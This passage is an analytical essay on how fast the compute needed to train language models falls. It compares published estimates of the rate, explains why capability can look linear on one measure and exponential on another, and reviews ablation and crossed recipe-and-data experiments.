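The largest gap in the evidence is on post-training, because companies publish so little about the compute they use for it that nobody can estimate a reliable trend. The only figure Ho found for the yearly gain was 3-fold, an informal estimate that Anthropic gave without explanation. Benchmark scores include the benefits of post-training, but the compute figures mostly leave out the compute used for it, so the newer estimates can overstate the fall. Scher thinks the omitted compute was under a tenth of the pre-training compute for most models in his data, though not for Grok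 4. If so, the error was small, but it will grow if developers shift more of their compute to post-training.

Ho notes that his own estimate of 10-fold a year is hard to reconcile with how little model designs have changed. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2, so at that rate its methods should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs look fairly similar. DeepSeek-V3 uses a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes each token, and has newer versions of some other components, but these changes don't obviously account for a factor of a million. Ho thinks that better data explains much of the gain, and that some improvements save more compute at larger scale, but he isn't sure that these explanations are enough.

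Part of the puzzle may come from applying a recent rate to all six years. At a halving time of eight months, the gain over six years is 512-fold. Ho thinks progress may have sped up.

A direct comparison with GPT-2 gives a much slower fall. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) compares it with nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training nanochat cost about $73, against roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a 600-fold fall. Byrnes attributes about 6-fold of this to cheaper hardware and roughly divides the remaining 100-fold into 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from fuller use of the hardware and 8-fold from better data. Fuller use of the hardware doesn't reduce the number of operations, so the fall in FLOP would be about 40-fold, a halving time of 16 months.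 A ten-fold fall every year would have reduced FLOP ten-million-fold over the same period. This is one comparison at a very low level of capability, and the breakdown is a guess, but it is strong evidence against extending the recent rates back to 2019 for models of that size.

### Amodei's four-fold guess

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has seen much more unpublished data than any of these researchers. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he guessed that the rate was "maybe ~4x/year". He described a stream of improvements that each cut the compute needed for a given capability, many by a factor of about 1.2, some by 2 and a few by 10. He also cited the 1.68-fold yearly gain that Hernandez and Brown found for image classifiers, and thought progress had probably sped up since.

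It is unclear what Amodei's figure of 4 includes. He counts running a model more efficiently on its hardware as an improvement of this kind, says that new hardware has the same effect, and notes that the 1.68 figure excludes both. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year. If Amodei's figure includes hardware gains of that size, all other improvements together contribute about 2.7-fold a year.

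Byrnes objects that the figure probably involves double-counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and problems connecting them lower the share of their capacity it can use from 60 to 40 per cent. If its engineers then restore the share to 60 per cent, they might reasonably call this a 1.5-fold improvement. But a forecaster who assumes that the company always uses about 60 per cent of its chips' capacity has already included this gain in the growth of training compute, and would count it again by multiplying that growth by 4. Estimates based on the number of operations in the final training run, such as Scher's and those in *Rosetta Stone*, don't have this problem.

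Byrnes also argues that 4-fold a year is implausible because it would mean a gain of about 16,000-fold over seven years. This argument is weaker, because Amodei was guessing the current rate and said that it had been lower. Five years at 1.68-fold followed by two at 4-fold would give only about 200-fold. Byrnes considers this reading but maintains that Amodei must mean at least 3,000-fold, though the essay doesn't have to be read that way. Byrnes adds that he has no experience training language models.

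### The cost of running models

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. They then looked only at open models, to remove the effect of competition on prices, and divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left about 3-fold a year for better algorithms. This estimate concerns the cost of running models, so it does not directly support the slower estimates for training. Over the same period, the price of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year because those models were larger and wrote longer answers.

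Byrnes suggests that distillation, which trains small models on the outputs of large ones, explains most of the 3-fold fall. As the largest models improve, so do the small ones, and each year a small model passes a score that used to require a large one. If he is right, the compute needed to run a model of fixed capability could keep falling even if the compute needed to train the large models from scratch did not.

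Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines this figure with three estimates of training efficiency and gets about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. He focuses mainly on the efficiency of running models because he wants to know how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips could support. His result is useful for that question, but it isn't an estimate of the fall in training compute.

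### The estimates side by side

Meta reports in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that its new pre-training recipe reaches the same capabilities as Llama 4 Maverick, its model from a year earlier, with less than a tenth of the compute. Meta based this figure on a scaling law fitted to a series of its own small models, which avoids comparing developers with different resources but relies on extrapolation. Meta had also just rebuilt its whole system over nine months. A company that does this can adopt several years of other companies' improvements at once, so its compute needs may fall much faster than the field's.

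At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) finds that the compute needed falls only about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size are held fixed. This estimate excludes gains from better data, which the other estimates include.

The table converts the estimates to halving times. Ranges are in brackets, and they are not all the same kind of interval.

| Estimate | Period | Yardstick | What it counts | Fall per year | Halving time in months |
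|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The eight-month estimate | 2012–2023 | Perplexity | Pre-training, no distilled models | 2.7 | 8.4 (5–14) |
| Scher, median | 2023–2025 | Index of ten benchmarks | Catch-up, with distillation | 16 | 3.0 |
| Scher, weighted mean | 2023–2025 | Same | Same | 57 | 2.1 |
| Scher, overall expectation | 2023–2026 | Judgement | Catch-up | 20 (2–200) | 2.8 (1.6–12) |
| Ho and colleagues, capability records | 2023–2025 | Index of 38 benchmarks | Mostly pre-training compute, no known distilled models | 6 (1–50) | 4.6 (2.1 to no fall) |
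| Same, highest b | 2023–2025 | Same | Same | 9 (3–40) | 3.8 (2.3–7.6) |
| Same, k from all models | 2023–2025 | Same | Same | 2.7–3.5 | 6.6–8.4 |
| Same, lines through cheapest models | 2023–2025 | Same | Catch-up | 10 (2–400) | 3.6 (1.4–12) |
| Same, least squares | 2023–2025 | Same | Mostly pre-training compute | 20 (7–40) | 2.8 (2.3–4.3) |
| Ho, best guess | Early 2026 | Judgement | All training, including post-training | 10 (2–50) | 3.6 (2.1–12) |
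| Amodei | Early 2025 | Judgement | Training cost, perhaps including hardware | 4 | 6 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Recent years | Equal performance | Compute, kind not specified | 2–6 | 4.6–12 |
| Meta | 2025–2026 | Scaling law | Pre-training at one company | More than 10 | Under 3.6 |
| Byrnes, nanochat | 2019–2026 | GPT-2's benchmark score | Training cost without hardware gains | 1.9 | 13 |
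| Gundlach and colleagues | Up to 2025 | Benchmark scores | Running cost without hardware gains | 3 | 7.6 |
| Tadepalli | Several | Several | Running and training combined | 2.5 (1.5–7.5) | 9 (4–20) |

Most of the recent training estimates imply a faster fall than the eight-month estimate, but this is weak evidence that progress has accelerated. The newer estimates use benchmarks instead of perplexity, and their data include reasoning models and, in some rows, distillation. Showing an acceleration would require the same measure for both periods.

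## Why the same progress looks linear on one scale and exponential on another

People may also disagree about whether AI capability is growing linearly or exponentially because they plot different quantities on the vertical axis, even when describing the same models and the same fall in compute requirements.

### From exponential efficiency to a straight line

Suppose that a capability index rises by a fixed amount each time effective compute doubles, as Ho and colleagues assumed in *Rosetta Stone*. Let F be actual training compute, T the halving time and t the time in years, with a and k as constants. Efficiency is 2^(t/T), so

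capability = a + k · ln(F · 2^(t/T))

capability = a + k · ln F + (k · ln 2/T) · t

If F stays the same, only the last term changes, and it grows by the same amount every year. Exponential growth in efficiency therefore gives linear growth in the index.

For example, suppose the compute needed for a fixed capability halves every two years, and a made-up index rises 10 points whenever effective compute grows tenfold. Doubling effective compute then adds about 3 points, so better algorithms add 1.5 points a year. If developers also quadrupled the compute they used each year, that would add another 6 points a year.

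The table follows a developer who always trains with 10²² FLOP. The loss comes from the invented curve in the first section, L = 1.7 + 0.5/(C/10²²)^0.15, where C is effective compute.

| Year | Compute needed for a fixed capability | Efficiency | Index | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 50 | 2 | 103 | 2.15 |
| 4 | 25 | 4 | 106 | 2.11 |
| 6 | 12.5 | 8 | 109 | 2.07 |
| 8 | 6.3 | 16 | 112 | 2.03 |
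| 10 | 3.1 | 32 | 115 | 2.00 |

Efficiency grows exponentially and the index grows linearly, while the loss falls by slightly less each period. Someone who saw only the loss might conclude that progress was slowing, although the halving time never changed.

The straight line depends on k staying constant. If extra compute added fewer points at larger scale, the index would flatten even with a constant halving time. Ho and colleagues estimated k from only 12 models, so the evidence that it is constant is weak.

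### Restretching the index

If we replace each index score I with J = 10^((I − 100)/10), the new score is 1 at the start, 2 after two years and 32 after ten, so it grows exponentially. The models' order and capabilities stay the same.

Benchmark results can't show which version is right. In the Rosetta Stone index, a model with capability c has an expected score of

1/(1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

on a benchmark with difficulty d and slope s. If x is e^c and y is e^d, the same formula becomes

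x^s/(x^s + y^s)

Both versions predict the same score for every model on every benchmark. If c grows linearly, x grows exponentially. "Capability grows linearly" and "capability grows exponentially" can therefore both be true, if the first claim is about c and the second is about x.

Restretching the index also leaves the halving time unchanged. Two models that score equally on the old index score equally on the new one, so the compute needed to reach a given level is the same on both.

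### Epoch's index and METR's time horizon

Two well-known measures of AI progress differ in this way. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI developed from the Rosetta Stone index, has risen roughly linearly, with a steeper slope since 2024. The time horizon measured by the evaluation organisation METR has grown exponentially.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the time horizon as the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length means how long the task takes a human expert, not how long the AI works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays skilled people to do the task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve for each model:

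chance of success = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln m)))

Here m is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Epoch AI's index uses the same formula, with ln h as capability and ln m as difficulty. METR reports h itself, so linear growth in ln h appears as exponential growth in hours. The main difference is that METR times or estimates how long tasks take humans, while Epoch AI infers difficulty from the models' scores.

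METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for its original set of tasks and for a larger one. The doubling time since 2019 for the larger set uses old results for the three earliest models.

| Models released from | Original set (170 tasks) | Larger set (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A single exponential would give about the same doubling time in every row. Growth has been faster in recent years, though the estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

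METR's doubling time of 3.6 months doesn't measure how fast compute requirements fall, because the time horizon also rises when developers use more compute. Ho's best guess for the halving time of training compute is also 3.6 months, but the match is a coincidence. Suppose the horizon is proportional to effective compute raised to a power p, and actual compute grows fourfold a year. A doubling time of 3.6 months means the horizon grows tenfold a year. If p is 1, effective compute also grows tenfold, so efficiency grows 2.5-fold and the halving time is nine months. If p is 0.5, effective compute grows 100-fold, so efficiency grows 25-fold and the halving time is 2.6 months. Without a good estimate of p, METR's trend is little help in choosing between these rates.

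Equal multiples of task length aren't equal steps in difficulty for AI either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may explain part of the faster growth since 2023, but not the growth after February 2025. Between 2023 and then, horizons on METR's larger task set rose from about 3.5 minutes for the early versions of GPT-4 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

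The slope of Epoch's index can change too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's progress on the index since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as in the preceding year and a half (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times). If k is constant, doubling the slope of the index squares the yearly growth factor of effective compute, for example from 10-fold to 100-fold. Outsiders can't fully check METR's assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

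### Does capability have a natural unit?

Some critics argue that it makes no sense to ask whether capability itself grows linearly or exponentially, because capability has no natural unit. A person who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than one who gets 4, but not necessarily 50 per cent better. Epoch's index doesn't solve this problem, because its zero and unit are arbitrary. GPT-5 scored about 2.7 on the original scale and scores about 150 on the current one. The spacing between models also depends on the assumed S-shaped curve, and a different curve could fit the benchmark scores about as well but space the models differently.

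Measuring capability in hours gives strange results. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 5 hours, and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the step between these two versions would be larger than all the progress that led to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the step is about one and a quarter doublings, compared with more than six between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. The logarithmic scale is more believable, but it isn't necessarily the true scale of capability.

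The exponential could also come partly from how the time people need grows with a task's difficulty. If each equal step in difficulty multiplies that time by the same factor, a model that improves by equal steps in difficulty at a steady rate will have an exponentially growing time horizon.

Compute, money and task length do have units, and each has a true zero. Measurements can therefore support or refute the claim that the compute needed to reach a given score halves every two years, or that the time horizon on a given set of tasks doubles every few months, whether or not capability has a unit. Forecasters can answer the critics by making all their exponential claims about quantities like these.

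A doubling time is also less sensitive to some errors than the horizon itself. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, but the doubling time is still right. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler found that accounting for uncertainty in the human times changed doubling times by less than 10 per cent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR may have used stronger people to time the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time, but this remains untested.

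Task length can be a poor measure of useful work even though it has a unit. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, unlike most jobs. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures from OpenAI and Google on their own internal work with horizons inferred from the same models' scores on Epoch's index. At an 80 per cent success rate, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio wouldn't affect the doubling time, but Naam argues that the ratio is growing, which would mean that horizons are growing more slowly on real work. His evidence covers only a few months and relies on horizons that METR did not measure directly.

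High index scores have the same limitation. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index.

### A sigmoid fitted to METR's data

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argues that METR's data do not support exponential growth. The paper fits a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 leading models released between 2019 and November 2025. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that starts out like an exponential and then levels off. The fit puts the inflection point, where the curve is steepest, at 6 June 2025, after which each month would add fewer minutes to the horizon than the one before.

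The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison favours the sigmoid, because Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimise squared error in minutes, while METR fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon. Squared error in minutes also gives most of the weight to the newest models, which have the longest horizons. Missing a horizon of 160 minutes by 10 per cent adds 256 to the total squared error, while missing one of 5 minutes by half adds about 6. The sigmoid also has an extra parameter, and both curves were tested on the data used to fit them. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair, and present their work as a plausible alternative, not a definitive rebuttal.

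The date of the inflection point also depends on the vertical axis. The logarithm of a sigmoid has no inflection point, because its growth slows from the start. The claim about June 2025 is about minutes, so it can be tested.

A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which here is 6 June 2025. OpenAI's o3, released shortly before that date, had a horizon of 94 minutes, and Grok 4, released shortly after, had one of 109, so the ceiling must be about 200 minutes. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks. METR had published a result for it in December 2025, but it was not among the 15 models. That result alone could not refute the sigmoid, because its interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes includes the 200-minute ceiling.

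The estimate for Opus 4.6 is much stronger evidence. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, entirely above the ceiling. METR had by then switched to the larger set of tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 per cent, but raising the ceiling by the same percentage would bring it to only about 5.2 hours, still below the interval. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues were reporting horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, so the simple sigmoid was wrong.

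Ge and colleagues also had a second model, in which the horizon is the product of two factors, one for the base model and one for reasoning, each following its own sigmoid. This model stayed close to METR's original trend until about July 2026 and then levelled off. Under the original trend, in which the horizon doubles every seven months, the 173-minute horizon of the best AI model in their data would have grown to about 9.5 hours by November 2026. The 27-hour result is nearly three times that, so it counts against the second model too, although the change of tasks makes the comparison less exact.

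They still proved that a product of sigmoids that level off at different times can keep growing rapidly until the last one levels off. An exponential trend may therefore depend on new techniques arriving as old ones stop producing gains.

### When does a curve flatten?

METR rejects the sigmoid because it sees no sign of a slowdown, and because small differences in early data can produce very different ceilings. The ceiling is hard to estimate early because the percentage by which a sigmoid falls below a pure exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. At 5 per cent of the ceiling, it is only 5 per cent below the exponential. No one could detect a gap that small in horizons as uncertain as Opus 4.6's, where the top of the interval is 12 times the bottom. The lack of a visible slowdown is therefore evidence only against a nearby ceiling.

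In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander accepts that every exponential must eventually flatten but argues that knowing this doesn't help anyone predict when. For example, he notes that official forecasters repeatedly and wrongly predicted that the growth of solar power was about to level off. His example of a trend that did flatten is the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engines and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. An engineer could have predicted that limit from an understanding of the engines, but not from the shape of the early curve.

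For a trend that nobody understands, Alexander suggests Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a process will typically last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, and in his version of the rule, the chance that it lasts at least s more years is 7/(7 + s). This gives a median of seven more years and a 22 per cent chance that it ends within two.

This result is a useful answer to anyone who assumes the trend is about to end, but it depends heavily on the starting date. If the relevant trend began with the first reasoning model in September 2024, it was about two years old in late 2026, and by the same rule it had roughly a 50 per cent chance of ending within the next two years.

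## What happens when old and new methods are retrained side by side

The exponential model assumes that separate savings in compute multiply. Released models are a poor test of this because each combines many algorithmic changes with its own data and budget. Some researchers have therefore trained old and new methods themselves, changing some parts and keeping the rest the same.

### When savings multiply

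Training compute is the number of tokens times the operations per token. Savings multiply when they reduce different factors, so if one method halves the tokens and another halves the operations per token, using both cuts compute to a quarter.

Overlapping savings don't compound like this. Suppose a training run uses 100 units of compute and spends half of them on repeated web pages. Method A deletes the repeats, which leaves 50 units. Method B skips pages the model already predicts well, which removes 40 units of repeats and 10 of other pages, so it also leaves 50. Each method alone gives a gain of 2, and multiplying those gains would give 4. Using both methods actually leaves 40 units, a gain of 2.5.

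The measured gain from each part also depends on whether researchers add it to the old procedure or remove it from the finished one. Adding A or B alone to the old procedure gives a gain of 2, but removing either from the finished procedure only raises compute from 40 to 50, a gain of 1.25. When savings overlap like this, multiplying the gains measured by removal gives too low a total, about 1.6 here. When parts depend on each other, the product is too high, because removing one part also makes the others less effective, so each seems more valuable than it is.

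If researchers measure each improvement against the best method just before it, the gains for a fixed capability multiply to the total. Any overlap between improvements shows up as a smaller gain for the later one. Overlap is therefore mainly a problem for estimates that combine separately measured gains. It would make the fall slower than exponential only if it grew as methods accumulated, so that each new method reduced compute by a smaller factor.

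### Replacing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one component at a time to see how much each contributed. They compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. A model with that loss is very weak, with a perplexity of about 200.

| Component | Newer choice | Older choice | Compute-equivalent gain |
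|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function (the non-linear step in each layer) | SwiGLU | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Positional encoding (how the network represents word order) | Rotary | Sinusoidal | 1.44 |
| Place of normalisation (rescaling of the network's internal numbers) | Before each block | After each block | 1.87 |
| Type of normalisation | RMSNorm | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) | AdamW | SGD | 1.67 |
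| Learning-rate schedule | Cosine | Others tested | Under 1.05 |

They also put back older versions of the activation function, positional encoding, normalisation and learning-rate schedule, all at once. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern model would be 3.55 times as efficient as this older one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They then compared the modern model with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading type of language model before the transformer. The predicted gain, again found by multiplying, was 21.7 times, but the measured gain was 7.9 times.

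The two comparisons amount to one piece of evidence. The prediction is about 2.7 times too high in both, because the LSTM comparison only multiplies the prediction and the measurement by the same factor of roughly six, the gain from switching from the LSTM to an early transformer. The test of whether gains multiply therefore rests on four fairly minor components.

Overlap also probably doesn't explain the shortfall. The researchers measured the gains by replacing parts of the finished model, and overlap would have made the product of those gains too low. It was too high, which suggests that the parts depend on each other. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar explanation, using cars as an analogy. A Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than in a Model T, so swapping only the engine would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

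The size of the shortfall is also uncertain. The 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to models of several sizes, while individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9. Recalculating the LSTM step from those runs and multiplying the gains from each step gives a prediction of about 7.8 for the full comparison, only 1.3 times the measured gain of 5.9.

Even so, the result is a good reason to distrust long lists of separately measured improvements. Gundlach and colleagues calculated their own total gain at small scale, about 76-fold, by multiplying their measured 7.9 by estimates from other research: 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into tokens. That total is wrong if these gains don't multiply either.

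Better tuning of the older methods could also shrink the individual gains. The researchers note that SGD long seemed inherently worse for training transformers than Adam, the optimiser AdamW is based on, until a 2025 study found that the right settings nearly closed the gap.

### Seven recipes and seven datasets

These ablations kept the training data fixed, but Millidge argues that data matters more than anything they varied. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes this to a larger dataset containing synthetic mathematics, code and questions close to what benchmarks test. He also points out that the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from AI developers.

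Millidge acknowledged that he had no detailed evidence and proposed an experiment that would train a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe on 2022 data and again on 2025 data, using the same compute each time. Patel and Han ran a larger version of this experiment for *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, which the Dwarkesh Podcast published in September 2026. They chose one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the collections from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb.

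They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten relatively easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, because losses on different training texts aren't comparable. They used five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and looked for the best model size at each budget. The resulting curves of score against compute showed how much less compute a newer recipe or dataset needed to match an older one.

The table shows the gains from 2019 to 2025, with ranges of one standard deviation in brackets. The last row shows what the combined gain would be if the two separate gains multiplied.

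| Source of the gain | Total gain | Gain per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 12.0 | 1.51 (1.45–1.57) | 20 months |
| Model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 (1.19–1.29) | 3.2 years |
| Both, measured together | About 15 | 1.57 (1.49–1.65) | 18 months |
| Both, by multiplication | About 44 | 1.88 | 13 months |

Data was the larger source of the gains, as Millidge had bet. But the experiment didn't test most of the data he had in mind. Its datasets were mainly different selections from the same web scrape, and they lacked the synthetic and expert-written material that developers now buy or generate.

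The yearly gains are averages between two endpoints, so they can't show whether the rate was constant. Progress in between was uneven. Training on the Pile, a collection that includes computer code, court opinions and biomedical papers, gave much worse results than training on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think much of this material helped little on OLMES, which tests ordinary English.

Gundlach doubts that data quality explains so much of the gain. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, while modern replications usually use each page once, so comparisons with the original model combine the effects of better text and less repetition. He estimates that better quality alone gives a 2- to 4-fold gain. Repetition is a good objection to comparisons with the original GPT-2, but it doesn't explain the 12-fold gain, because Patel and Han trained every model themselves.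 At 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens. OpenWebText has about 9 billion, so the run wouldn't need to repeat any text.

The choice of benchmarks is a more serious problem. Modern data filters favour educational text, which resembles what many benchmarks test. A different set of benchmarks could have shown a much smaller gain from data, or a larger one.

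### Why 15-fold and not 44-fold?

Upgrading both the recipe and the data gave about a third of the gain predicted by multiplying their separate gains. If new data alone gives a 12-fold gain, adding a new recipe multiplies that by only about 1.25, instead of the predicted 3.7.

Noise explains part of the gap between the joint rate and the product, but probably not all of it. If the errors in the three yearly rates are independent, the gap is about 2.3 standard deviations, which would be fairly unusual by chance. But the true errors are larger than the published ones, as Patel and Han say of the model recipes, because they could do only limited tuning. Extrapolation is a less likely cause. They had to extrapolate for the Pile and for a recipe called NeoX, which both did worse than the 2019 baseline, but the joint gain compares only 2019 with 2025.

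The gains from better training recipes and cleaner text could plausibly overlap. For instance, a more robust recipe may help more on messy text, so cleaning the text would remove some of its advantage. Patel and Han saw sudden training instabilities when they ran their GPT-3 recipe on the Pile, but one such case is weak evidence.

They nevertheless conclude that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. At 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, they trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset and fitted this formula:

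score = average + effect of the recipe + effect of the data

A model that adds separate effects for recipe and data explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores. The other 12 per cent includes interactions between recipe and data as well as noise, which can't be separated because each combination was trained only once.

This result is compatible with the shortfall, because an additive formula, which has no interactions, can fit well even when the overlap is large. Suppose that recipes and data both improved in even steps on a logarithmic scale and overlapped just enough to reduce the combined gain from 44 to 15. An additive formula would still explain about 97 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of efficiency across the 49 combinations. Most of that variation comes from the difference between old and new methods, whether or not the gains from recipes and data overlap.

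Effects that add in test scores also needn't multiply in compute. Suppose that the first tenfold increase in compute raises the score by 3 points and the next tenfold increase raises it by 6. Better data and a better recipe each add 3 points, so each alone is equivalent to ten times the compute. Together they add 6 points, with no overlap. The first 3 points are equivalent to a factor of 10, but the next 3 are equivalent to a factor of only about 3.2, because the score now rises faster with compute. The combined gain is therefore a factor of about 32, not 100.

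The published figures are not enough to determine how much each explanation contributes. The joint halving time of 18 months is the better estimate of the rate of progress at this scale because it comes from a direct comparison. The 13-month figure depends on an assumption that the same experiment contradicts.

### Byrnes's inventory

Byrnes reaches a similarly slow rate for recipes by listing the known improvements. He thinks core learning methods have contributed perhaps a 10-fold gain since 2018, excluding the transformer and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data. He credits mixture of experts with 2- to 3-fold, the minor components that Gundlach and colleagues studied with less than 1.5-fold together, and methods outside their study with another 2-fold. A 10-fold gain over eight years is about 1.33-fold a year, which halves the compute needed every 2.4 years.

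Byrnes puts hardware-specific optimisations in a separate category, such as spreading the work across more chips, moving data around a chip more efficiently and storing numbers with fewer bits. Most of these don't reduce the number of operations. They can speed up a careless first implementation perhaps 20-fold, but the gains are limited because a chip can't be more than 100 per cent busy and a number can't take up less than one bit. A commenter on his essay listed the share of peak chip performance that large training projects reported between 2019 and 2025. It ranged from 30 to 55 per cent, so engineers mostly kept utilisation steady as their systems grew.

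The same commenter objected that the inventory relies on a study of about six changes when developers have published more than 40. These include better ways of balancing the work in a mixture of experts, predicting several tokens at once, and an optimiser called Muon, which the commenter credits with a gain of about 2-fold. One of the ablation study's authors replied that many of these came after mid-2023, where the study ends. After such comments, Byrnes raised his estimate from 3–5-fold to 10-fold. Such a large revision to a list meant to cover the known methods suggests that the estimate is still quite uncertain.

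A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun gives an independent check. Contestants train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible, using the same data and the same eight-chip setup. According to METR (2026), 77 successive records between May 2024 and March 2026 cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold gain. Gundlach estimates that nearly all of the gain came from using fewer operations.

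This would be a halving time of about four and a half months, but most of the gain came from catching up with existing methods. METR classified each record and found that ideas imported from existing papers and software contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0 and newly invented ideas only 1.6. Gundlach estimates that the gain, spread over the whole period since GPT-2 in 2019, is about 1.6-fold a year, a halving time of about 18 months.

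That is still much faster than the 1.24-fold a year that Patel and Han found for recipes. One likely reason is that contestants tune everything for one small model and one target, while published recipes have to work more generally. The contest's founder has said that some of the winning tricks probably won't work on larger models.

Gundlach also estimates that adding better data would raise the total gain from about 30-fold to 300-fold, or roughly 2.2-fold a year. This estimate multiplies the gain from methods by the gain from data. If the product were three times too high, as it was in the crossed experiment, the total would be about 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

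### Does nanochat confirm the inventory?

Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, the small model that matches GPT-2's average score on 22 benchmarks for about one six-hundredth of the cost. *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (Karpathy, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-2 for a week on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips, while nanochat trains in about three hours on eight Nvidia H100s. Karpathy attributes the saving to better hardware, software, algorithms and data, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

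Byrnes divides the saving into four factors, which he chose so that they produce the right total. This shows that his account can match the total, but other combinations would fit equally well. For example, he attributes a 6-fold saving to cheaper hardware, but Gundlach calculates that the hardware price of an operation fell about 11-fold between 2019 and 2024. Using 11 would reduce the fall in FLOP from about 40-fold to 22-fold and lengthen the halving time from 16 to 19 months.

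Counting GPT-2's operations directly wouldn't be much more reliable, because OpenAI never said how many passes the training made through the data. Gundlach assumes ten and thinks the true number could be a third or three times that. Nanochat is therefore good evidence that the cost of reaching GPT-2's level fell enormously, but poor evidence of why it fell.

### What small-scale experiments miss

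The largest runs in the crossed experiment used 10¹⁹ FLOP. Chinchilla, from 2022, used about 59,000 times as much. Small experiments can make progress look slower than it is, because some improvements save more compute at larger scale and others exist mainly to make large runs possible. Patel and Han argue that making large runs possible was the main contribution of model research. Large training runs can become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow, and many changes to model design prevent this. These problems are minor at 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the changes show almost no gain at that scale.

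Small experiments can also make progress look faster than it is. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits a lot from carefully selected text. A large model may do better with more text of lower average quality, because strict filtering leaves so little text that the developer has to repeat it. Some tuning gains also disappear at larger sizes. Karpathy found that many, but not all, ideas tested on small versions of nanochat carried over to the full model, and that settings have to be checked at the final size.

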